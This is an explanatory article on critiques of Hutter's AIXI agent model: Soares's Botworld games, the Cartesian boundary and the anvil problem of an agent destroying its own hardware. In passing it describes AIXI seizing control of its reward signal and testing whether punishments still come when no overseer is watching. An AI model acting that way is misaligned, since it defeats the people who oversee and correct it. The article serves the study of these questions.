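# "Failures of an Embodied AIXI" and the Cartesian boundary problem

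## AIXI and the line between agent and world

*Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014) is a post on the forum LessWrong by Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Soares claimed that a machine running AIXI, or a computable version of it, would fail systematically if it were part of the world it acted on, because in some situations the machine's own program or the heat of its processor affects the result, and AIXI controls neither. The scope of this claim depends on exactly how Hutter defined AIXI.

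### How AIXI chooses

Hutter first described AIXI in a report of March 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains the simplest version, which fits on one line. The agent interacts with its environment in cycles numbered from 1 to m. In each cycle the agent performs an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns a percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess player, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent's only aim is to maximize the sum of its rewards.

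AIXI has to learn how its environment works as well as plan. It starts out knowing nothing, so it considers every computable environment at once. An environment is a computer program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, cycle by cycle, without access to future actions. The program does not have to explain where the actions come from. They are a free input, like a video game player's button presses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe this comparison as a frequent one in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

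AIXI also needs to weight programs by how probable they are before any percept arrives. It uses the Solomonoff prior, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2 to the power of minus n. A 3-bit program gets 1/8 and a 6-bit program gets 1/64, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. These odds stay the same as long as both programs print the percepts that AIXI receives. If one prints something else, AIXI permanently eliminates it, and this is the only way AIXI learns. Random environments need no special treatment, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

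Suppose these two programs are the only candidates left, and the agent has two buttons. Under the 3-bit program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. Under the 6-bit program, the left also gives 1, but the right gives 5. The programs' weights, scaled to sum to one, are 8/9 and 1/9. With one cycle remaining, the expected reward is 1 for the left button and 5/9 for the right, so AIXI presses the left.

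With three cycles left, AIXI tries the right button instead. Pressing left three times is worth 3 and gives the agent no new information. Pressing right once and then reacting to the result is worth 31/9 on average, or about 3.4. With probability 8/9 the right button gives no reward, and the agent goes back to the left button and collects 2. With probability 1/9 it gives 5, and the agent presses it twice more for a total of 15. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, describes AIXI as exploring only when the information is likely to raise later reward.

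No fixed list of three button presses is worth more than 3 in this example. The extra value comes from letting the second choice depend on the first percept, and this is why Hutter's formula alternates between averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

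It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is an environment program, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its Solomonoff weight.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$ is the string of percepts that $q$ prints when it reads the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
- $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$ are the observations and rewards of all cycles. Those before the current cycle, $k$, have already happened; the rest are possibilities. The last sum runs only over programs that print exactly this string.
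- $r_k+\cdots+r_m$ is the total reward from now until the last cycle, $m$, which is the end of the agent's lifetime.
- Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ adds up over every percept that could arrive in that cycle, and each $\max$ takes the best action for that cycle given everything before it. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action itself, $a_k$, instead of its value.

The weights in the formula don't add up to one, but this doesn't matter because dividing them all by the same number doesn't change which action is best. More recent papers often use a shorter notation. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) combines all the environments, each with its prior weight, into a single mixture called ξ, and defines AIXI as the best policy in ξ. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on the history of actions and percepts.

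### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, but no agent can earn the highest reward in every environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an example with two environments. In the first, an agent that starts with action 1 receives a reward of 1 forever, and an agent that starts with action 0 receives a reward of 0 forever. The second environment swaps these rewards, so whichever action an agent takes first, it receives no reward in one of the two environments.

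In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter used the same average to measure intelligence. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, so AIXI has the highest score by definition.

How much this is worth depends on the choice of $U$, since a program's length depends on the language it is written in. For pure prediction the choice matters little, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives a very high probability to zero reward forever if the agent departs from some chosen policy. An AIXI with this prior sticks to the policy as long as its expected rewards don't fall too close to zero, and because it never departs, it never discovers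 that the prediction is false. Under a different choice of $U$, the same agent can have a Legg-Hutter score arbitrarily close to the minimum. This is a serious problem for the claim that AIXI is *the* optimal agent, but Soares's objection is a separate one that would stand even if everyone agreed on the right $U$.

### AIXItl, the computable version

Nobody can run AIXI. Hutter calls it limit-computable, which means a computer can produce a series of guesses at the best action that will eventually settle, but there is no way to tell when it has. Wyeth and Hutter add that finding the exact best action, rather than one within a small margin of it, may be harder still.

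For this reason Hutter also defined AIXItl, the version that Soares imagines inside a robot. It considers only programs of length at most l and allows each at most t computing steps per decision. These programs are candidate agents, not environments. Each one proposes an action and gives it a rating, which is its estimate of the reward to come.

A candidate could rate itself too highly, so AIXItl first goes through every string of a given length and keeps those that are valid proofs, in a fixed system of logic, that some candidate never overrates itself. A candidate overrates itself if its rating is above the reward that one should expect, under the Solomonoff prior, from letting it act. AIXItl then discards candidates longer than l. In each cycle it runs all the remaining ones for up to t steps and performs the action with the highest rating; a candidate that runs out of time gets a rating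 of zero. Since there are about $2^l$ programs to run, each decision takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, not counting the initial search for proofs. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, $2^l$ is more than $10^{30}$.

In his abstract, Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more intelligent than any other time t and length l bounded agent", the kind of claim that Soares disputed. The theorem behind it covers only programs with a short enough proof that they never overrate themselves, and "effectively more intelligent" compares the programs' ratings of themselves rather than the rewards they earn. Hutter acknowledges that a program might act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high rating, or might rate itself fairly but lack a short enough proof that it does.

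Another restriction matters more for Soares's argument. The ratings refer to the mixture of environment programs, which read only the agent's actions. In a world that also responds to an agent's code, two agents that would act alike can get different rewards, and the theorem does not establish which of them does better. So a game that AIXItl loses to a smaller program does not refute Hutter's mathematics, because the mathematics does not cover that situation.

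### Three assumptions in the Cartesian boundary

Hutter models the agent and environment as two separate machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and the environment writes percepts on the other. The machines do all other computation on separate work tapes, which Hutter describes as "mutually inaccessible". This separation is commonly called the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes it as a barrier through which only sensory bits and action bits can pass. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", and *Embedded Agency* (2019), which sets out MIRI's research on agents that are part of their world, uses AIXI as its model of an agent separate from its world. The boundary consists of three assumptions that can fail separately.

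One assumption in AIXI is that an agent affects the world only through its chosen actions. $U$ receives only the program $q$ and those actions. Two agents that choose the same actions are therefore interchangeable in every environment AIXI can consider, even if only one has code that a stranger could read and trust, or one answers instantly while the other heats up the room. Soares built his two games, Precommitment and HeatingUp, around the fact that physical computers have readable code and give off heat.

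AIXI also assumes that the same maximization will choose all its future actions. The $\max$ operators after the first express this assumption: AIXI evaluates its current action as if it will make the best choice in every later cycle up to $m$. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's policy as fixed and never overwritten by anything that happens in the environment. The formula can handle some breakdowns. For example, Hutter treats a robot's flat battery as a reward of zero from then on, which is a stream of percepts like any other. But the formula does not account for a robot that goes on acting after its program has changed, whether the robot or something else changed it. In a reply under his post, Soares granted that AIXI could notice a machine labeled "AIXI" and reason about changes to it. It would still act as if its own later choices did not depend on that machine. This leads to the anvil problem,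 the worry that AIXI would wreck its own hardware.

Finally, the agent's own computation need not appear in any hypothesis. One of Soares's commenters discovered this while trying to show the opposite. The commenter imagined an environment program that simulates the whole room in physical detail, including the computer, its camera and its output wire. The voltage on the simulated output wire still has to come from outside the simulation, because the action enters there. If a laser cut the simulated computer in half, the next action would still appear on the wire. The commenter later wondered whether Hutter's mathematics works like this. The formula suggests that it does, since the actions are among the inputs of $U$. However, a particular program could still compare the incoming action with what its simulated computer would have done, and print different percepts when the two don't match.

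AIXI has to leave itself out of its hypotheses. They are environments that a computer can run, or at least approximate from below, and AIXI is incomputable, so no hypothesis can contain an exact AIXI. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AIXI cannot consider itself as embedded in its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, describes the same difficulty with two agents. If two AIXIs share a world, each faces an environment outside its own hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives any probability. Theorems that require the true environment to be in the class, a condition known as a grain of truth, then apply to neither. AIXItl is computable, but no candidate it considers can work through AIXItl's computation step by step, because one of its decisions takes about $2^l$ times as long as it allows any candidate to run.

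An environment program can contain a very close approximation of AIXI. The commenter who described the simulated room had argued at first that this was sufficient, because after enough percepts AIXI would give most of its weight to programs in which a machine much like itself sits in the room and produces its actions. Another commenter answered that AIXI considers every computable account of the environment but only one account, fixed in advance, of its own workings and of the channel between itself and the environment. On that view, the machine in the room is just another object in the environment, however closely its behavior matches AIXI's.

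## Soares's two games, where the agent's own code matters

To test AIXItl as part of a world, Soares needed a world where programs are objects that others can read, copy or destroy. He and his colleague Benja Fallenstein built one, called Botworld, in the weeks before Soares joined MIRI full time on April 1, 2014. They intended to use it to study agents that modify themselves.

### Botworld

Botworld is a grid of cells. Each cell is either a wall or a square that can hold any number of robots and items. Every robot carries a small computer whose memory consists of registers. One register holds the robot's program, another its input and a third its output.

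At the start of each time step, the simulation reads a command from each robot's output register, such as an order to move or to lift an item. It carries out the commands and writes a report to each robot's input register of what happened in that robot's square. Then it runs every robot's program for a limited time, so the program can leave a command for the next step. A player's score is the value of the items that robots are carrying in the player's home square when the game ends. The score doesn't depend on any single robot, because robots can take each other apart and build new ones.

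Robots in Botworld have an inspect command that reveals the exact contents of another robot's registers. Two robots that act alike can therefore earn different rewards. Suppose one robot pays only robots whose program is "do nothing ever". A clever robot might deduce that doing nothing pays, and then do nothing, but it would get no money because it would still have the wrong program.

Soares first used a game like this against AIXI in the comments on Botworld's release. A commenter objected that AIXI learns from experience, so nobody should expect it to win a game it plays only once. The game in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* repeats for as long as the agent needs and requires something less strange than an inert program.

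### The Precommitment game

The game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell, its home, with an item worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with an item worth $100. Omega has shields, so Rob can't destroy it in time. Omega is willing to trade its item for Rob's, but only if it can see beforehand that Rob will keep its side of the deal. To win, Rob has to do one thing in each step:

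1. Move right, into Omega's cell.
2. Arrange its first eight registers in the form that Omega requires, and wait for the inspection.
3. Drop the $1 item while Omega drops the $100 item.
4. Pick up the $100 item.
5. Move back to the left cell.

Omega can't simulate Rob's program, which may be enormous, so it relies on a simple check of the eight registers, R0 to R7.

| Register | Role or required contents |
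|---|---|
| R0 | The program that is running |
| R1 | Input |
| R2 | Output, which holds the robot's next command |
| R3 | Nothing |
| R4 | The command to drop Rob's item |
| R5 | A wait loop that runs R6 when it ends |
| R6 | A short program that copies R4 into R2 and then runs R7 |
| R7 | A wait loop that can run any code when it ends |

A wait loop keeps a robot idle until the next step. Botworld empties the output register just before it runs a robot's program, so a program can leave a command there and loop until the register is empty. When the loop in R5 ends, R6 issues the command to drop the item, and the loop in R7 keeps Rob idle while the drop happens. Rob cannot back out during this sequence, but he is free again once the loop in R7 ends, and the registers after R7 can contain anything. Omega will never trade with a cheat, though it may turn away robots that would have traded honestly.

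MIRI published a short program that wins the $100. Soares didn't consider it intelligent, because it is a fixed list of moves written by someone who already knew the rules. He wanted a general learner that could discover what Omega requires, which should be possible because Rob can inspect Omega's code too. So he imagined AIXItl running on Rob's computer. It receives percepts through the input register and acts through the output register. Its reward is the value of the items in the home square if Rob finishes there, and zero otherwise. The game restarts every five steps, and Rob's memory carries over.

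AIXItl never wins the $100, even by accident, because no command it can put in R2 will rearrange the other registers into the form Omega requires. A larger AIXItl, or one with more training, has the same problem. Soares adds that AIXI itself would fail in a universe capable of running it. Either can earn at most the $1 that Rob had at the start.

More learning would not help AIXItl here. After enough rounds, it could correctly predict that Omega will keep its item whatever command appears in R2, and correctly decide to stay home with its $1. No better strategy exists for an agent that controls only R2. The short program does better because its author also controlled the other registers.

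### The HeatingUp game

Soares realized that an Omega who reads source code would strike people as unrealistic, so his second game has no code inspection. It is a thought experiment rather than a Botworld program because Botworld doesn't model heat.

Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. Rob's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
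| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob can exploit only after a long computation to find out how, and that computation heats up its processor. Omega can measure the temperature, and it defects if and only if Rob heats up. Defecting guarantees Omega 1, whereas cooperating with a hot Rob risks leaving it with 0. Omega can safely cooperate if Rob stays cool, because Rob can't exploit without running the computation.

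A Rob that stays cool and cooperates gets 2. Even AIXItl's easiest decisions take an enormous amount of computation, so Omega always finds it hot and defects, and AIXItl gets 1. Soares notes that AIXItl can't consider suspending its computations for the length of the game.

One commenter suggested that Rob could instead run hot in every round and still cooperate most of the time. Omega then couldn't use the temperature to predict Rob's next move. If Rob exploits in a fraction p of the rounds and Omega cooperates regardless of the heat, Omega averages 2(1 − p), which is more than the 1 it gets by defecting as long as p is below one half. Rob would average 2 + p, more than he gets by staying cool. AIXItl already runs hot in every round, so its heat might not hurt it against an Omega that adapts in this way. Soares replied that his Omega openly follows a fixed rule, and that other versions of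 the game may well reward other strategies.

His example therefore depends on Omega's commitment as well as the laws of physics, and on a leak that the agent can predict. In their report on Botworld, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a computer's waste heat usually affects the world too unpredictably for an agent to gain by choosing its pattern. HeatingUp avoids this problem because only the overall temperature matters, and a long computation reliably raises it.

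### The argument behind the games

Both games support the same argument, which has three premises:

1. AIXItl controls its output, but not the program that produces the output.
2. In some worlds, the reward depends on that program or on the physical effects of running it.
3. An ideal agent should be able to win in such worlds.

Soares concludes that AIXItl is not the best agent within its limits of length and time once it is part of a world. This follows without the third premise, because MIRI's short program earns $100 where AIXItl earns at most $1. Soares uses the third premise to show that the loss is AIXItl's fault. He acknowledges that for any agent, someone can invent a game that punishes specifically that agent, but he argues that his Omega doesn't single out AIXItl, since it will trade with any robot that passes the check.

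A commenter pointed out that Hutter's theorem is limited, so AIXItl's claim to optimality was weaker than Soares implied. This is correct, but AIXItl still loses both games.

### Connecting the output to the program

Soares anticipated one objection to the first premise and agreed with it. If AIXItl stayed outside Botworld and its action was to choose Rob's program, it could learn to choose the winning one. The problem arises when AIXItl itself has to run on Rob's computer, and in the real world every agent people build will have to run on some computer.

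The obvious fix is to let AIXItl's output rewrite Rob's registers. One commenter argued that this wouldn't change AIXItl itself. Hutter's agent outputs a string of bits, and any robot needs a component, which the commenter called a router, to turn those bits into actions. If the router couldn't move the robot to the right, even the most intelligent program couldn't do so either, and nobody would blame the program. On this view, Soares had given his robot a bad router.

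Soares replied that with this wiring, the machine would no longer be AIXItl in the formal sense. Hutter's proofs assume that the machine keeps running AIXItl. If its output can overwrite its program, that assumption may fail after the first step, and then no theorem guarantees that the new program will learn anything or even have a model of its environment. The commenter is right that Hutter's definition doesn't specify what the output bits do, but the wiring that gives AIXItl access to the $100 also removes the reason to expect it to act intelligently.

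A commenter, AlexMennen, expected such a machine to do very badly because it would start with no good model of self-modification, and its first experiments would almost certainly replace it with something useless. AlexMennen thought any agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its world, not just AIXItl, would have the same problem unless self-modification were too difficult to do by accident.

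Another commenter proposed a way to make the experiments safe. The robot would run AIXItl as a virtual machine whose actions are complete programs for the robot. Before running one of these programs, the robot would back up its current state in a register that isn't executing. The new program would then take over, and its final instruction would be to reload the backup. The programs would be written in a language in which every program eventually stops, and they would have no access to the backup, so AIXItl could try a terrible program and still make the next decision.

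The rules of the Precommitment game don't seem to prevent this. Omega checks only eight registers, so the backup could sit in a ninth, and R7 could reload it after the trade. The programming language would need a wait loop that is certain to end, which Botworld's steps make possible. Soares's claim that AIXItl can't win therefore depends on how he connected it to the robot. The backup could also help in HeatingUp if AIXItl could choose a simple cooperative program before Omega began measuring and reload itself afterward.

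However, the backup works only because a human designer put it somewhere Omega doesn't check. The commenter conceded that AIXItl would have no control over it and that something in the environment could interfere with it. A stricter Omega might demand that the ninth register be empty too. The commenter suggested letting AIXItl's programs choose where to store the backup, with a check that they always restore it. In another exchange, Soares granted that a variant of AIXItl with access to its own registers could probably be made useful, but he thought this was a backward way to study self-modification when researchers could use a simple model designed for the purpose.

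### How often an agent's code matters

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's coauthor, responded to Soares's argument about a decade later in a LessWrong post that addressed many criticisms of AIXI. He first presented the post as a rebuttal of nearly all of them. He later called that a drastic overstatement and said many of the criticisms were roughly correct but not formal enough. Wyeth and Hutter then examined AIXI's "commonly asserted failures" rigorously in their paper.

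Wyeth objects that AIXI is incomputable, so it has no source code for an Omega to read. He accepts that Soares mostly avoids this mistake by putting AIXItl in the robot. But AIXItl is only one way of approximating AIXI, and another might behave differently in the same game. The Precommitment game therefore shows only that AIXItl loses with a particular wiring, and each other design would need a separate argument.

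Wyeth also objects that situations like these "occur approximately never in practice", and he finds even the example with heat far-fetched. In most puzzles about an agent facing a predictor, the predictor responds only to what the agent would do, not to whether its program is in Java or C++. If other parties might read an agent's code and manipulate it, he would rely on good security and cryptography. He considers this an engineering problem that a general theory of ideal agents doesn't have to solve.

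Soares had already admitted that his scenarios might be improbable. He designed the Precommitment game to make the failure clear, and he needed only one possible case to refute a claim that AIXItl is better than every other agent within its limits. Wyeth's objection counts more against the idea that researchers should worry about exposed code in particular. But Soares also had reason to care about self-modification because MIRI was concerned with an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. Such an AI would have to acquire new computing resources and redesign itself while keeping its goals stable. AIXI is a poor model of this process whether or not anyone reads its code.

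### Would a human do any better?

The commenter who blamed the router also questioned whether an ideal agent should be able to win these games. Humans can't turn their brains into a fixed list of commands by force of will, and they can't stop their brains from giving off heat. If humans would lose too, the games don't show that humans have an ability AIXItl lacks.

Wyeth makes a similar comparison. He imagines a doctor who will cure a patient's life-threatening condition only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. The patient would have no chance of producing most patterns, because people can't precisely control their neurons. The best the patient could do is concentrate on certain kinds of thoughts.

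Soares answered that human failure is no reason to stop caring about a problem, and that an ideal artificial agent should be able to win at HeatingUp. A comparison with humans can't settle whether AIXItl meets that standard, but it does count against treating the games as evidence that AIXItl is less capable than a person.

Another commenter doubted that humans would lose. A person could sit in a bath of ice water or take a sedative, and an observer could verify that this had reduced their ability to think. These are ordinary actions that happen to affect the brain. A robot running AIXItl might have a similar action if one of its commands temporarily slowed its processor. AIXItl could learn that this command tends to come before a higher reward without understanding that the processor is its own. Soares's robot has no such command, and the result in HeatingUp also depends on this.

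Wyeth suggests giving the agent the ability to direct its own thoughts. An inner program that approximates AIXI would choose which computations an outer program runs, and it would observe their progress along with its normal percepts. A commenter under the 2014 post had briefly proposed much the same thing. Wyeth thinks this design would be enough for human-level performance when others can see the agent's code, without abandoning AIXI as a framework.

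Wyeth's suggestion grants part of Soares's case, because he says that, except in special cases, any agent needs access to its own thoughts to succeed at such tasks. The suggestion also leaves the inner program outside the agent's control. That program still takes up memory that Omega could read, and it produces heat. Wyeth admits that stopping at one level is a little inelegant, but he doubts that further levels of thinking about thinking would help much in practice.

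### What Soares concluded

Soares's own conclusion was modest, despite the argument it caused. He called AIXI a useful model and said that a physical AIXItl would be extraordinarily powerful. But he argued that it wouldn't be literally ideal, so building a general AI isn't just a matter of approximating AIXI more closely. In the comments, he described this claim as fairly weak and obvious, and he was glad that his critics accepted it. He hadn't found a way to let AIXItl reason about its own code without losing many of the properties that made it attractive. He invited researchers who liked AIXI to look for one while MIRI worked on other models, including one called space-time embedded intelligence.

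Soares also considered a defense of AIXI as a standard of measurement that nobody would have to build. Researchers could compare a real agent inside the world with an imaginary AIXI outside it, and the closer the agent came to matching AIXI, the higher its Legg-Hutter score would be. Soares replied that this score also assumes the agent and environment are separate, so it can't be applied directly to an agent that is part of its world. He thought a modified version might be possible but didn't know how to construct one in general.

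One commenter disputed the word "failures". In some nuclear reactors, the reaction slows down as the core heats up, and the commenter said that this safety property is a failure only if the goal is to build a bomb. By the same reasoning, an AI's inability to rewrite itself could be an advantage. Wyeth shares some of this attitude. He wants to delay AI that improves itself, and he would like to see a proof that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves.

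## Would AIXI destroy its own hardware?

An older objection to AIXI is that it would wreck the machine it runs on. The LessWrong wiki entry *Anvil Problem* traces it to a comment that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, posted on March 15, 2008. Someone had remarked that people could build a working AI from AIXItl with enough computing time. Yudkowsky replied that sooner or later AIXI and AIXItl would both "drop an anvil on their own heads" to test some hypothesis that this brings a reward. In his view, neither can represent the possibility that an event in the outside world could change its own computation. He added that Hutter's mathematics assumes an agent always has a chance to recover what it loses.

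### Bensinger's argument

Rob Bensinger developed Yudkowsky's comment into a full argument in two LessWrong posts in 2014. He imagines that people find a computer powerful enough to run AIXI and reward it for scientific discoveries. AIXI does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it picks up an anvil and drops it on itself. Bensinger's explanation has three steps:

1. Every hypothesis in AIXI is a program that keeps printing percepts. AIXI can ask what it will observe after the anvil lands, but not whether it will observe anything.
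2. Adding programs that can halt would not help. A halt instruction takes extra bits, and nothing in AIXI's experience favors it, so a shorter program that fits the same past and simply carries on will get more weight. A program that prints only blanks after the impact has the same disadvantage.
3. More data about the hardware would not help either. With a mirror, or a scanner that reads its transistors, AIXI could learn in detail how its computer works. It would still expect its future actions to come from the same calculation, whatever happened to that computer.

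In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, the second of the two posts, Bensinger restated the point, saying that AIXI can consider every way the world could be but not every way AIXI could be located in it.

Bensinger wanted to replace Solomonoff's method with what he and Yudkowsky called naturalized induction, in which an agent learns about a world that contains it. Such an agent would need bridge hypotheses, guesses about how its experiences correspond to physical events. In an earlier post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, he compared two explanations an imaginary agent named Cai might give for the same experiences. One has a simple bridge and complicated physics, and the other has a more complicated bridge and much simpler physics. Both fit everything Cai has seen but predict different futures, so Cai has to consider the simplicity of the bridge and the physics together. AIXI can't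 do this because it has a fixed bridge, in which its percepts are whatever the environment program prints. Bensinger acknowledged that his alternative was still informal and might have flaws.

Bensinger regarded the anvil problem as one symptom of a deeper fault. Two others were that AIXI would seize control of its reward signal and that it wouldn't make intelligent upgrades to its hardware. AlexMennen proposed a variant that values patterns in the environment program instead of its own rewards. Bensinger expected this to make the reward problem easier, but the variant keeps Solomonoff induction, which he blamed for the anvil problem.

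Wyeth later wrote that he had never seen anyone argue the anvil problem very rigorously. Wyeth and Hutter's theorems are about what a variant of AIXI can learn, not whether it would destroy itself.

### Can AIXI foresee the harm?

According to the anvil argument, AIXI can't represent its own thinking as something a physical machine does, and therefore can't foresee the harm of losing that machine. The first claim is largely correct because, as explained earlier, actions enter every environment program from outside and no program can contain an exact AIXI, but the second claim doesn't follow from it.

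A commenter under Bensinger's second post pointed out that some environment programs ignore all of AIXI's actions after a certain event. Bensinger also published comments from three anonymous AIXI specialists, one of whom made the similar point that if one action starts to have the effect of another after cycle 718, that is a different computable environment, which AIXI already considers.

A constructed example shows what AIXI does with such a program. AIXI gets a single chance to drop an anvil on its computer. Dropping it pays 2 now, and working instead pays 1. Afterward, an agent that is still intact earns another 5. Only two hypotheses remain:

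- H1, which is 3 bits long: AIXI's actions always take effect.
- H2, which is 6 bits long: after the drop, AIXI's actions have no effect and its reward is 0.

| | Total reward if H1 is true | Total reward if H2 is true | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the anvil | 7 | 2 | 7 − 5p |
| Work | 6 | 6 | 6 |

AIXI drops the anvil if p, the probability of H2, is below 0.2. The Solomonoff prior favors H1 by 8 to 1, so p is 1/9, the drop is worth about 6.4, and AIXI drops the anvil.

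In this example, AIXI represents the harm correctly and includes it in its calculation, but it drops the anvil because it assigns the harm too low a probability. It can't learn about the danger in time because H1 and H2 predict exactly the same percepts until the anvil falls, so nothing it sees beforehand can change p.

### Death as the end of the percepts

Under H2, AIXI continues to receive percepts after the drop, each with a reward of 0, whereas Bensinger was concerned with the percepts stopping. Hutter's original formula counts only programs that print percepts up to the last cycle. Wyeth notes that the latest definition of AIXI does allow the percepts to end, because some programs get stuck in a loop and never print again.

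Martin, Everitt and Hutter used this possibility to define death in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). If an agent's probabilities for all possible next percepts add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is its probability of dying in that cycle. They proved that a reward-maximizing agent values death exactly as it would an endless series of zero rewards. The agent can therefore reason about dying without an explicit concept of death, and H2 is a fair model of death for this purpose.

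Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what such an agent does, but here it can, because the value of death stays at zero. Martin and colleagues showed that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards range from 0 to 1, and will seek it if they are all negative. In the anvil example, suppose the percepts stop after the drop under H2, and subtract 6 from every reward. Working is now worth −6 and dropping the anvil is worth −5 + p, so a higher risk of death makes the drop more attractive. Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect as a tripwire that would make an AI shut itself down once it became intelligent enough to be dangerous.

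The paper also found that AIXI grows more confident of its survival the longer it lives, however dangerous its world is. For every risky environment there is a version with the risk removed, and each cycle that AIXI survives is evidence for the safe version. If the risk is 10% per cycle, the odds of the risky version fall by a factor of about eight in 20 cycles. This applies only to the risks that AIXI takes, so it can continue to believe that some untried action would kill it. In the anvil example, years of safe work would leave the probability of H2 at 1/9.

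These theorems assume that the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, which is false if the environment contains AIXI's own computer. They show that AIXI can assign a probability and a value to death, but not that it would correctly predict what destroys its hardware.

### What AIXI could learn beforehand

The example follows Bensinger in making H2 longer than H1. A commenter called Cyan doubted that this would still be true of the programs that survived long training. People know without having tried it that a falling anvil would kill them, and Cyan expected AIXI to learn this the same way. The shortest programs that fit a lot of data should be those that model how the world works, including what happens to computers under anvils. A program that predicted normal experiences after the impact would need extra bits to make an exception for one particular computer.

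If Cyan is right, the lengths in the example should be swapped. With H2 at 3 bits and H1 at 6, p is 8/9 and dropping the anvil is worth only about 2.6, so AIXI would not drop it.

Another commenter answered that every program already has to treat AIXI's computer as special, because the program has to specify where the percepts come from and where the actions go. Cyan replied that this kind of special treatment is consistent with ordinary physics and that AIXI could learn it.

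Who is right may depend on what the anvil hits. The program described earlier simulates a whole room and feeds AIXI's actions into the computer's output wire. If the anvil crushes the camera and the wire, the program needs only ordinary physics to predict that the picture goes dark and the robot stops moving. If the anvil crushes only the processor, the program continues to feed actions into the intact wire, so AIXI expects to carry on as before.

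Bensinger doubted that AIXI would treat even the complete destruction of its hardware as a loss. It might expect to affect the world by other means, perhaps more easily without a clumsy robot body. He compared this to the belief that brain damage harms the mind but death sets it free.

A commenter called V_V objected that the anvil has little to do with how an agent represents itself. Any agent that learns by trial and error can make a mistake it can't undo. Humans avoid many of these mistakes because they are born knowing some things, such as that losing a finger is bad. V_V thought an AI operating without supervision would need something equivalent. One of the anonymous specialists agreed that every learning agent has this problem, whether or not it knows its own algorithm.

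Bensinger replied that people don't rely only on instinct. They see others die and conclude that they could die too, because they consider themselves one mind among many. If AIXI saw an identical machine crushed, its own percepts would continue, so it would have no reason to apply the lesson to itself. Bensinger granted that every learner makes mistakes when it lacks data, but he argued that AIXI's mistake comes from a bad prior. In the example, V_V's point is that no learner has seen what happens after the drop, while Bensinger's complaint is that AIXI starts with odds of 8 to 1 against the danger.

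Other commenters suggested ways to give AIXI the missing evidence safely. One proposed putting several AIXItls in a room and letting each read the others' percepts. After an anvil hit one, the rest would read garbage from it and might conclude that anvils would do the same to them. Another imagined a single agent running on machines in several cities. Each time it lost a machine, it would be unable to see or act in that city, so it could work out what losing all of them would mean.

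### Punishment and pain

Programmers could also punish AIXI whenever it reached for the anvil. In the example, any penalty above 4/9 makes working the better choice, even if AIXI has no information about why the penalty exists.

Bensinger discussed this at length in his second post, which is a dialogue between himself and a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia. He saw three problems with it:

- AIXI would learn which things its programmers consider dangerous, and they might overlook an unusual threat.
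- A small penalty might not deter AIXI if it suspected that a large reward lay at the bottom of a cliff.
- AIXI would notice that punishments come from people pressing a button, and might test whether the cliff was still unpleasant when nobody was there.

Xia replied that Solomonoff induction is extremely good at generalizing, so AIXI should recognize a ninth deadly thing after seeing eight. This reply doesn't solve Bensinger's third problem, because AIXI would be generalizing correctly if it concluded that punishments require a person to give them.

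Hutter doesn't expect AIXI to drop the anvil. According to Wyeth, he has always argued that people believed in an immaterial soul for much of history and mostly got along fine. He also thinks that AIXI would form a model of its hardware by using its camera to watch itself act, much as people see their hands when they write.

A commenter answered that human dualists had pain to protect them. People who can't feel pain injure themselves badly. Some poke themselves in the eye to get a reaction and go blind, or jump off roofs to impress friends. Others walk on a damaged foot until it becomes infected and has to be amputated. The survival of human dualists therefore doesn't show that an agent can stay safe by reasoning alone.

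Wyeth agreed that it would be wise to include something like pain. Engineers have to specify the source of AIXI's rewards anyway, so they could add sensors that lower the reward when the robot's body is at risk. AIXI could respond to these signals long before it understood them. But he thought a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn to protect itself without pain sensors, if its designers changed how it interprets its own past actions.

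### A version of AIXI that notices tampering

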